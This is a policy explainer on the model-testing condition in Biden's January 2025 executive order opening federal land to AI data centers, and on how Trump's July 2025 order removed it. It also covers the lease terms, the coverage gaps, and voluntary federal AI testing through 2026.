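# Safety conditions on US AI infrastructure and the 2025 change of administration

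## Background: federal power over AI infrastructure and the events of 2023 to 2026

Safety conditions on AI infrastructure are terms that a government attaches to the land, computing power or money it offers AI companies. In January 2025, six days before he left office, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that opened federal sites to the largest AI data centers. The order required companies that built on these sites to let a government institute evaluate the models they developed there. President Donald Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any lease carried this condition. The institute kept testing models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and this testing grew in 2026.

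In AI policy, "compute" means the chips, data centers and electricity that companies need to train and run their models. Policymakers are interested in compute because it is physical, unlike a model, which is a file that anyone can copy. A data center needs a site, a power supply and permits, and the federal government has some say over all three.

### Why companies want federal land

Getting enough electricity is usually the hard part of building a large data center. Trump's July 2025 order on data center permitting (reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*) set its threshold for a data center project at 100 megawatts of new load. That is roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes, and the biggest planned projects are far larger. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, part of the nuclear weapons complex, the government has picked a contractor to negotiate a lease for a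 data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Few places have room for a power station of that size next to a computing campus.

The Department of Energy inherited large, isolated tracts from the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, some with transmission lines that once carried the enormous amounts of power needed for uranium enrichment. One of these is at Paducah, Kentucky, where a planned data center campus is priced at $100 billion (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). The department forecast that the campus would create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). When it advertised two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025, it promoted the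 nuclear industry, infrastructure and expertise already there (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

The permitting benefits of federal land are more mixed. A big project may need federal approval under the clean air, clean water and endangered species laws wherever it is built, and leasing federal land normally adds an environmental review because the lease is itself a federal decision. But the agency leasing the land is part of the same government as the permitting offices and can get them to act faster.

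All this gives the government leverage over AI companies. Although it would need a statute to force a private company to open its models to inspection, it needs much less authority to refuse to lease land to a company that won't allow inspection. But companies put most of their data centers on private land, so a condition on federal land influences them only to the extent that the federal site saves them time or gets them power they could not find elsewhere. The government's leverage is strongest before a company signs a lease. An administration that badly wants data centers built, for the jobs or for the race with China, also has reasons not to insist on strict conditions.

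### Executive orders

Biden put the testing condition in an executive order, a written directive from the president. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of the term. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction for members of Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only when it draws on a power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him.

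Executive orders bind government officials. The American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order* describes an order as a first-person text from the president to others in government. A president can therefore tell the Secretary of Energy what to put in a lease, but a company has no obligation until it signs that lease or an official uses a statutory power over private firms. Executive orders also routinely close with a clause stating that they create no right enforceable in court against the government, as Trump's orders of January 20, January 23 and July 23, 2025 do. If an agency left a required term out of its leases, an outside group could not sue based on the order alone.

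An executive order stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. Revoking it normally takes only another signed order, with no vote in Congress. Richards gives the example of a notice that federal contractors had to post, telling employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required it in April 1992, Bill Clinton dropped it in February 1993, George W. Bush brought it back in February 2001, and Barack Obama dropped it again in January 2009.

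Congress can stop this back-and-forth by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. But it rarely acts on executive orders at all, and one study that Richards cites suggests that it has modified fewer than 4 percent of them. Easy revocation also helps anyone who later wants stricter rules. Trump's June 2026 order rules out mandatory government clearance of new models, but the law firm Linklaters (2026) warned AI developers not to count on that, since a president can repeal this order as easily as any other.

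### The 2023 order and its revocation

Biden's first big order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, applied to private firms. Section 4.2 of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over private industry for the national defense, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to demand information from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large, general model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control.

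These companies had to report three kinds of thing to the government:

- their training plans, and how they secured the training process;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of a computing cluster also had to report if its machines were in one data center, on a fast network, and its theoretical capacity reached 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they achieve only part of the theoretical speed.

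Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required companies to hand over test results, but did not require them to let government staff test a model. Linklaters slightly overstates the order when it says that it imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to establish regular reporting under the order, but never finalized it. The January 2025 order went further by requiring access to the models themselves, but only from developers that chose to build on federal land.

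Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. That order repealed 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list in the Federal Register (2025). The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI.

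The revocation removed the instruction to the Commerce Department but did not change the underlying statutes. It also left in effect an older emergency declaration about foreign cyberattacks, which the 2023 order had amended. Trump confirmed this in a letter to Congress of March 17, 2025, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A later president could use the same powers again unless Congress repeals them.

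Revoking an executive order does not by itself undo what agencies did under it. In Executive Order 14179, issued on January 23, 2025, Trump instructed his science adviser, his special advisor for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order. They were to identify any that conflicted, or might conflict, with the goal of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

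Repealing a regulation can take months or years, but the exemption clause meant an agency could stop applying it sooner by exempting everyone. But Trump did not abolish everything that had grown out of the 2023 order. Biden-era offices and agreements could continue if nobody judged them to be obstacles, as the government's testing of models broadly did.

### What it takes for a condition to last

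A testing condition is durable if it remains legally valid (legal force), officials apply it in practice (application), and some body has the staff, money and access to do the testing (capacity). These three requirements apply to all the leases, agreements, regulations and bills in the sections below, and meeting one is little evidence of meeting the others.

The January 2025 order was in force for 190 days, and in that time no lease included its testing condition. Executive orders often fall short of their goals, though this case is extreme. Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes about one of Obama's orders that an order alone is not always enough, even where the president has wide latitude to set policy.

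Safety conditions can also be applied without legal force, though outsiders may have trouble seeing it. On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

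The testing institute's capacity depends on its staff and budget. It is a small division of the Commerce Department and has had three names, most recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and one ten-thousandth of the cost of the Paducah campus. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

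The institute's leadership was also in flux. A single White House official described a plan to transfer three of the institute's senior staff (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Days earlier, Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

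### Main events, October 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the 2023 order (Executive Order 14110). |
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute (AISI). |
| August 2024 | AISI signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. |
| September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes a reporting rule for developers of the largest models. |
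| October 2024 | Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI that gives AISI a role in voluntary testing. |
| January 14, 2025 | Biden signs the January 2025 order (Executive Order 14141), with the testing condition. |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148. |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on actions taken under the 2023 order. |
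| April 2025 | The Department of Energy asks companies for information on building data centers on its land. |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the July 2025 order (Executive Order 14318), which revokes the January 2025 order. |
| July 24, 2025 | The Department of Energy names four sites for AI data centers. |
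| November 24, 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program for AI in science (Executive Order 14363). |
| December 2025 | The Department of Energy announces Genesis Mission agreements with AI and computing companies. |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the June 2026 order (Executive Order 14409) on voluntary review of frontier models. |
| July 21, 2026 | World Nuclear News reports the choice of Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. |
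| July 29, 2026 | The Department of Energy announces the Paducah partnership. |
| August 3, 2026 | The White House declares its voluntary testing framework final. |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord. |
| October 4, 2026 | The Associated Press reports Clayton's appointment to lead the "Super Intelligence Force". |
| October 12, 2026 | Reuters relays the reported plan to move three CAISSI officials to the White House. |
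| November 8, 2026 | ABC News carries a report that CAISSI officials have received a request to report informally to a White House office. |

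## The testing condition in the January 2025 order

Executive Order 14141 was mostly about land and electricity. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), fills 21 pages, and the law firm Foley & Lardner said it was much more detailed than executive orders usually are. The testing condition is one of ten terms that the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy were to put in their leases. It would have applied to a company only after the government had found a site, invited bids and selected that company.

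### From site to lease

Section 4 of the order gave the two departments five and a half months to do all this. The land was for "frontier AI data centers", which the order defined as those able to produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art in performance or in the computing power used to develop it. The 2023 order had used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but this definition contained no number. The standard would have risen as the field advanced, and officials would have had to judge which facilities met it.

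| Deadline | Step | Section |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible. | 4(a) |
| March 15, 2025 | The Department of the Interior identifies land for clean power plants and, if possible, at least five geothermal zones. | 4(b), 4(c) |
| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy invite competing bids, which close within 30 days. | 4(e) |
| June 30, 2025 | Defense and Energy announce the winners and finish the framework for leases. | 4(g), 4(h) |
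| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to have issued all construction permits. | 4(a), 7(a) |
| January 1, 2026 | Companies aim to start construction. | 4(h)(i) |
| January 14, 2026 | Defense issues regulations to protect computing hardware on its sites. | 4(i) |
| December 31, 2027 | Data centers aim to run at full capacity. | 4(h)(i) |

The search favored places with suitable terrain, high-voltage lines nearby, clean air and few restrictions on land use. Before offering a site, each Secretary had to determine that it was available and that existing law allowed the department to lease it.

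Bidders had to name the site they wanted and explain how they would finance, build and eventually dismantle the data center. They also had to describe the frontier AI training they planned to do there and how they would guard against theft and sabotage. They did not have to submit a model for testing or report the results of earlier tests.

The bidder's safety and security measures were one of sixteen considerations that Section 4(g) listed for choosing among the bids. Others included the bidder's finances, AI staff, construction record and plans to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. The departments also had to pick at least one consortium of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified one applied. David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group, whom Hurley (2025) interviewed, still thought big, well-funded organizations were the most likely to respond.

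A winning bidder got only the chance to apply for permits and a lease, under a framework that each department had to finish by June 30. Bidding would have closed by the end of April, so companies would have known the ten lease terms in outline when they bid but might not have seen the wording until the government had publicly named them as winners. A company that objected to the wording then would have had some bargaining power, since the government would have needed to start over or lose months on a very tight schedule.

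### What the clause required

The testing condition, item (v) of section 4(h), applied to private companies "owning or operating" a frontier AI data center on a leased site. They had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, represented by AISI's director. The memorandum was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of AI models to assess their national-security or other significant risks.

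The clause applied to any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", and to any that a company handled in the same ways in the course of work there. A model that a company had trained on private land would therefore be covered once the company ran it on federal land. The phrase "other significant risks" also allowed for evaluations of dangers outside national security.

The White House fact sheet described the condition more narrowly than the order did, mentioning only evaluations of models "developed on federal sites". If the leases had followed the fact sheet, a company could have avoided testing by training its models elsewhere and using the federal site only to serve customers.

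The government needed some agreement of this kind because leasing land to companies gave it no claim on their models. Officials said the companies would own what they created on the leased land, Parvini reported in *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly* (2025).

A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement to cooperate, and it usually creates few or no duties that a court would enforce. Item (v) made signing the memorandum a term of the lease, which is a binding contract, so a company that refused to sign would have been in breach of its lease. After signing, a company that cooperated slowly would have been in breach only if the lease or the memorandum specified what cooperation meant.

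### The other security terms

Item (iv) required companies to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These standards were meant to protect everything of value at the site, including model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without paying to train it. AISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were to choose the standards, drawing partly on guidance NIST had written under the 2023 order.

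The same item directed AISI, regardless of any lease, to write security guidelines for training and running frontier models and to evaluate the security implications of publicly available models that it considered globally significant.

Item (vi) required companies to report who was financing the data center and the models running in it, and to limit the involvement of any investor to whom either department objected on national-security grounds. This could have affected a data center with money from a foreign government's investment fund, for instance.

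Item (vii) covered the use of AI in defense and intelligence. It required companies to take part in "regularly recurring assessments" of the national-security implications of models they developed on federal sites. They also had to give the government access to those models for national-security work, on terms at least as good as market rates. The assessments overlapped with AISI's evaluations, but officials would have been looking for useful capabilities as well as dangerous ones. In its fact sheet, the White House combined the two aims, promising evaluations of both risks and a model's potential to advance national-security objectives.

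The other six items had little to do with the safety of models:

- (i) set the target dates for construction and operation;
- (ii) required enough new clean power to match the data center's consumption hour by hour;
- (iii) made the companies pay all the costs, including environmental reviews and a market rent;
- (viii) required a plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms;
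- (ix) required companies to explore sources such as geothermal energy;
- (x) required developers to buy a share of their advanced chips from American factories, or to work toward doing so.

The fact sheet also listed high labor standards and prevailing wages among the lease obligations. In section 4 of the order, however, labor standards appear only in the rules for bidding and choosing winners, so a department could have signed a lease that did not mention them.

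### What the clause left open

Item (v) gave AISI no power to delay or block a release. If AISI had found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the clause would not have required the company to fix the model or hold it back. No one had to publish the results either.

The clause also set no schedule, so a company could have complied with item (v) by offering a model months after its launch. Testing is most useful before a release, when the company can still change the model easily. The clause did not specify what kind of access the testers would get. Evaluators learn less if they can use only the public version of a model than if they can turn off its safeguards.

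AISI could have tried to negotiate all of this in the memorandum. It would have had some leverage, because the company needed AISI's signature to meet the terms of its lease. But AISI would have been a small office holding up a project worth billions of dollars, under an order that called for construction to begin within a year. I expect most of the pressure would have fallen on AISI.

The order treated computing hardware more strictly than model testing. Section 4(i) required the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations within a year to protect the hardware on the department's sites, to include penalties, and to review the rules annually. The Secretary of Energy was to impose essentially the same requirements as far as the law allowed. A company that stalled on model testing would have faced only whatever consequences its lease and memorandum provided.

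The departments could also have left the testing condition out. Section 4(h) required the Secretaries to impose the ten terms only where their legal powers allowed it and where doing so fitted the needs of defense, national security or the public interest. A Secretary who thought testing would deter bidders could have argued that the public interest lay in getting data centers built. Outsiders could not have sued to enforce the order, so a company that wanted to avoid testing would have had to persuade only the department that owned the land. AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, accordingly classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

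Finally, the order provided no funding. Agencies were to carry it out subject to the funds Congress gave them, and each new memorandum would have added to AISI's workload.

### Which models the clause covered

A hypothetical AI developer leases land from the Department of Energy and builds and runs a frontier data center there. It has three models. It trains Model A at the federal site. It trains Model B at a private data center in another state, then runs it at the federal site for customers. It trains, stores and runs Model C entirely on private land.

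| Model | Testing clause, item (v) | Assessments and government access, item (vii) | Testing clause if the developer only rents capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained at the site | Covered | Covered | Covered, but only the leaseholder has to sign the memorandum |
| B: trained elsewhere, run at the site | Covered | Not covered | Covered, but only the leaseholder has to sign the memorandum |
| C: never at the site | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

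Model A would stay covered if the developer later moved it to private data centers, because the developer would still have trained it at the site. Model C would fall outside the clause even if it were the most dangerous of the three. A developer that wanted to avoid testing could keep its most sensitive models off federal land and use the site for everything else. But the clause would apply if engineers at the site modified Model C over a network, because they would be modifying it in the course of work there.

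It is less clear what would have happened if the developer had retrained a copy of Model A on private land. Item (vii) gave the government access to important resources derived from a model, but item (v) did not mention derivatives. AISI and the developer could have disagreed about whether the retrained copy was still a model developed at the site.

The last column of the table shows a bigger problem, which is that the requirement to sign the memorandum did not cover developers that rented computing capacity from the leaseholder. Many AI developers rent capacity from other companies, and the order provided for this on federal land. It allowed one company to own a data center, another to operate it and others to work there, and the rules for choosing winners referred to training by "third-party partners". But the order defined the "non-Federal parties" that had to sign as companies with a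 contract with the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy, and a developer that rented from the leaseholder would have a contract only with the leaseholder.

Models A and B would still be on the list of models to evaluate. But the company responsible for helping AISI evaluate them would be a landlord, which might have no right to hand over its tenant's weights or give testers special access. The departments could have solved this by making leaseholders pass the testing duty on to their tenants, though item (v) did not require this. The problem is realistic because Amentum, the contractor the government later picked for Savannah River, is not an AI developer.

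### Where the idea came from

Several think tanks proposed similar exchanges in 2024. The Institute for Progress, which works on innovation policy, set out three goals in its series *Compute in America* (2024): to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, to develop new energy sources for it, and to speed up work on security technology that protects AI models. In the second part of the series, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta argued that the government was less likely to have meaningful oversight of the most powerful models if companies trained them abroad. They were especially worried about theft. They thought companies lacked the expertise to stop the best state-backed hackers, and that a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind its rivals.

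The proposal closest to the order was the Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024), which appeared four weeks before Biden signed the order. It recommended competitive leases for data centers on federal land, with stricter security than at ordinary data centers. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* also paired help for American AI labs with measures to stop them from endangering national security and public safety. OpenAI proposed AI economic zones that states and the federal government would set up together, according to PYMNTS's *An OpenAI Push for ‘Digital Enterprise Zones’ May Supercharge US AI Development*.

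These proposals help explain why the order offered land in return for security commitments, but they focused more on protecting models from theft than on testing what the models could do. The testing condition probably owes more to Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which the order cites several times and which gave AISI a role in voluntary testing. AISI already had testing agreements with two developers, so the drafters could attach an existing arrangement to a lease.

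The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*, published after the order, makes the fullest case for the exchange. It argues that companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and that good security becomes a sensible business decision if the government gives faster permits and help with energy only to companies that meet strict security requirements. The same reasoning could apply to testing, except that a company building on private land would avoid a requirement that its competitors on federal land had to meet.

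The Institute for Progress also pointed to precedents, including the CHIPS and Science Act. Companies that applied for semiconductor subsidies under the act had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department could take money back from companies that broke the conditions, but item (v) had no comparable penalty.

### Reactions in January 2025

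The administration presented the order as a national security measure. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, expected leading developers to want data centers of up to five gigawatts for training by around 2028. He argued that building them in the United States would keep adversaries from accessing powerful systems.

Most of the public response was about energy and the environment. Parvini reported that tech industry groups welcomed the order, while some liberal groups wanted stronger environmental protections. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who had warned Biden against fast-tracking data centers, praised the order for recognizing the risks to the grid and the climate. But he doubted that Trump would carry it out. The head of an association of state drinking water officials complained that the order did not require agencies to collect data on water use.

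The testing condition got little attention. Neither Parvini's article nor Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) mentioned it. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), written for companies that might bid, quoted most of the clause without comment. The firm was more concerned about the ambitious timetable and the state and local permits that the order could not speed up. Even Buchanan and Collins, two former Biden officials who worked on AI, later described the order in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) simply as an attempt to speed up construction of AI and clean energy infrastructure.

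Will LaRivee, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, discussed the condition, which he read as requiring data center owners and operators to work with AISI. He urged Trump to keep the order, pointing out that Trump's own 2019 order on AI had similar aims and that Chris Wright, Trump's nominee for energy secretary, was interested in geothermal power. But LaRivee thought the new administration might amend the order to put less emphasis on AI safety and on some kinds of clean energy.

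Other supporters of building on federal land wanted a new order. The Institute for Progress thought Biden's version did too little to speed up permits, was wrong to rule out ordinary gas power, and set security requirements too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* asked the government to replace the order with a similar one.

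None of these critics objected to model testing, but the order's other provisions put the testing condition at risk. Roll Call counted a dozen mentions of "clean power" in the order and noted that Trump planned to revoke Biden's climate policies. The Republican platform had also promised to revoke Biden's AI policies. The testing condition and the clean-power rules were in the same order, so Trump removed both when he rescinded it that July. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) described the rescinding order as a way to speed up permits.

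## How the condition was removed between January and July 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office but left the January 2025 order in place, and the testing condition stayed in force for another six months. The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense invited no bids in that time, so no company ever had to decide whether to accept the condition.

### Why Trump kept the order at first

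Two days after Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that Republicans thought it fitted some of their own goals. Trump also wanted more energy production and more data centers. *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) quotes him telling reporters in his first week in office, "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers."

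Journalists took this as a decision to keep the order. Shivaram called it a Biden measure that Trump wanted to keep, and in April AM 920 The Answer's *US energy department invites AI data center development at Los Alamos* reported that Trump had "no interest in rescinding" it. But in the remark both articles quote, Trump endorsed data centers on federal land without mentioning the conditions Biden had attached.

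Unlike the 2023 order, the January 2025 order imposed requirements only on companies that used federal land, so leaving it in force placed no burden on most of the industry for the time being.

Stargate, the biggest project of that week, did not depend on it either. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that they would invest up to $500 billion in data centers, and work in Texas was already well under way. GovCIO Media's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI EO, Shifts Development to Private Sector* noted that it was unclear how Stargate would work with Biden's order. The review that Trump ordered on January 23 covered actions under Biden's 2023 order, so it did not force a decision about his newer order.

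### What agencies did in six months

| Deadline in the January 2025 order | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible. | Energy named 16 potential sites on April 3. Defense offered no land publicly until October. |
| March 31 | Both departments invite competing bids. | Energy asked for information in April but invited no bids before the revocation. The Air Force invited proposals on October 15. |
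| June 30 | Both departments announce winners. | There were no bids to choose from. |
| June 30 | Both departments finish a framework for leases. | Energy was still gathering advice on lease terms in the spring, and on July 24 it had yet to publish eligibility rules. |

Outsiders cannot tell whether the Department of Energy missed the February deadline. The order did not require the departments to announce their sites until they invited bids, so Energy could have had its list ready on time. It found more than the minimum of three sites.

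The Department of Defense's actions are harder to establish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* reported that the Air Force had been studying locations since early 2025 and credited an order Trump issued in January, but the text it quotes is from section 9 of the July 2025 order. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* cites Trump's orders of January 23 and July 23 as the basis for its plans, but not Biden's. The Air Force's study of locations is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the Pentagon was carrying out Biden's instructions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers* described the October invitation as the Defense Department's first concrete step toward the land offers in the July order.

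The Department of Energy was further along, but it had no tenants either. On July 24, the day after the revocation, it narrowed its list of 16 sites to four. It expected to invite proposals "in the coming months" and possibly choose partners by the end of the year, according to the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025).

Neither department had signed a lease under the January 2025 order when Trump revoked it. No company had signed a memorandum of understanding under the testing clause either, because the clause applied only to companies that had won a site and signed a contract. AISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from August 2024 and were unrelated to the leases.

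Even if the government had met every deadline, it might not have signed a lease before the revocation. Winners announced on June 30 would have had 23 days to negotiate one, and the government would normally have had to finish an environmental review first. Because of the delay, nobody learned whether companies would have accepted testing in return for a site.

### The April request for information

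The Department of Energy's main step in these months was to issue a request for information, a public call for advice that agencies often make before inviting bids. Eleven of the 16 sites were national laboratories, among them Los Alamos and Sandia. The others included two former uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio.

Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) traced the idea to Biden's order. The Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) instead credited two of Trump's orders, one on AI and one on energy. The request also cited the department's support for the policy in Trump's order of January 23. Yet the timetable was close to Biden's. The department hoped construction would start by the end of 2025 and data centers would be running by the end of 2027.

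In *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*, the law firm Perkins Coie found the request "largely consistent" with the January 2025 order, except that the department no longer required clean energy. The department's press statement gave nuclear power as its only example of new generation, though the request listed sources ranging from solar arrays to gas turbines at the sites.

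Model evaluation is not among the seven subjects on which, by Perkins Coie's account, the department wanted advice. These were:

- interest in particular sites;
- data center designs and operating models;
- power needs;
- the finances and contracts involved in leasing;
- possible benefits and collaboration;
- economic, property and environmental matters;
- likely obstacles.

A later invitation to bid would have to describe security, along with acreage, water and restrictions on access. In that list, "security" seems to mean guards and fences more than the protection of model weights.

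This does not prove that the department had dropped the testing condition, because a request for information imposes no duties and the order attached testing to leases. But the department planned to use the replies to draft the terms of its property agreements. If it still meant to make tenants sign a memorandum with AISI, the request would have been a natural place to ask companies about it.

Perkins Coie also pointed out that the department's power to lease land comes from statutes, including the Atomic Energy Act. The department had already used competitive bidding to choose solar projects for three former or current nuclear weapons and research sites. It therefore did not need Biden's order to lease land for data centers. The order added a timetable and a list of conditions, and Trump could drop both without giving up the land program.

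### The July 2025 order

Section 4 of Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revokes the January 2025 order in a single sentence. It makes no exception for the testing condition or any other lease term.

The new order also defines the projects it helps in a different way. Biden's order was about data centers that could produce a frontier model. Under section 2 of Trump's order, a data center or a project to supply one qualifies if it meets any of four tests:

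- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The first three tests matter mainly for suppliers, such as chip factories and power plants. The order already defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so practically every such project passes the test on electric load, whether it trains a frontier model or runs an old one for customers. The order does not explain what it means for a project to protect national security.

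Under Section 3, the Secretary of Commerce must launch financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what the projects produce. The government could also have used this support to obtain model testing, by making access to models a condition of the money, but the order contains no such condition. Section 5 makes the money easier to hand out. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid does not give the government enough control to trigger an environmental review.

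Under Section 9, the Departments of the Interior and Energy are to authorize projects on sites they choose, after consulting industry and asking the Commerce Department which sponsors should get the sites. The Secretary of Defense is to lease military land competitively, but only when he considers it necessary or desirable.

Companies can get much of the order's help on private land too. Section 7 directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits "on Federal and non-Federal lands", and the financial support does not depend on where a company builds. This probably weakened the government's bargaining position over federal sites.

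### The lease terms compared

| Lease term in the January 2025 order | Closest counterpart in the July 2025 order |
|---|---|
| (i) Target dates for construction and operation | None. The deadlines apply to agencies. |
| (ii) Enough new clean power, matched hour by hour | None. Projects supplying gas turbines or coal power equipment can qualify for help. |
| (iii) Company pays all costs and a market rent | None. The order offers financial support instead, though a separate law requires a market rent for military land. |
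| (iv) Security standards, including protection of model weights | Partial. Leases of military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations". |
| (v) Memorandum with AISI on evaluating models | None. |
| (vi) Reports on investors, with limits on risky ones | None. |
| (vii) National-security assessments and government access to models | None for models. Leases of military land must support the department's energy, workforce and mission needs. |
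| (viii) Plan to offer spare computing capacity to small firms | None. |
| (ix) Exploration of geothermal and other clean sources | None. Projects supplying geothermal equipment can qualify for help. |
| (x) Purchase of American-made chips, or a plan to do so | None. Chip factories can qualify for help. |

Only the security term has a counterpart in the new order. That counterpart, force protection, is much narrower. It means keeping troops and bases safe, which does little to stop a hacker from stealing a model.

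The order dropped the terms on chips and investors along with the rest, even though they served aims that the administration shared. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on the same day as the order, recommended that the country's AI computing systems use American products and that foreign adversaries' technology be kept out of the infrastructure. The loss of the testing condition, taken alone, is therefore weak evidence that the White House objected to testing.

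Agencies could still add their own terms because section 10 left their existing legal powers intact. The Air Force did this in October when it offered 3,101 acres at five bases. It wanted at least fair market value for the land and about $250,000 toward its administrative costs. Bidders had to have developed at least three AI data centers of more than 100 megawatts in the previous three years. They also had to pay for their own power and water and show how they would protect supplies for the base and its neighbors. If a developer built a dedicated power source, the Air Force wanted first claim on the electricity during a grid outage.

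Parts of Biden's order came back this way, including the rule that companies pay their own costs. But the Air Force had its own reasons to insist on these terms, which protect it and the people living near its bases. It had less reason to insist on evaluations by the Commerce Department, especially as it expected the data centers to serve mainly commercial customers. Its guide to the program covers water, background checks and environmental reviews, but not testing tenants' models.

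### The reason the White House gave

The White House said in a fact sheet on the July order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, that Biden's order would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

The complaint about climate fairly describes the January 2025 order. Besides the clean-power term, the order directed the Department of Energy to draft rules for reporting the greenhouse gases from building and equipping data centers, and called for a voluntary national challenge to cut data centers' use of power and water.

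The complaint about diversity is harder to match to the text. In section 4, which contains the bidding rules and lease terms, the word "diversity" appears only in a passage about the geology of geothermal zones. The White House may have meant other provisions, such as those on labor standards, consultation with tribes and communities, and avoiding areas with a high cancer risk from air pollution.

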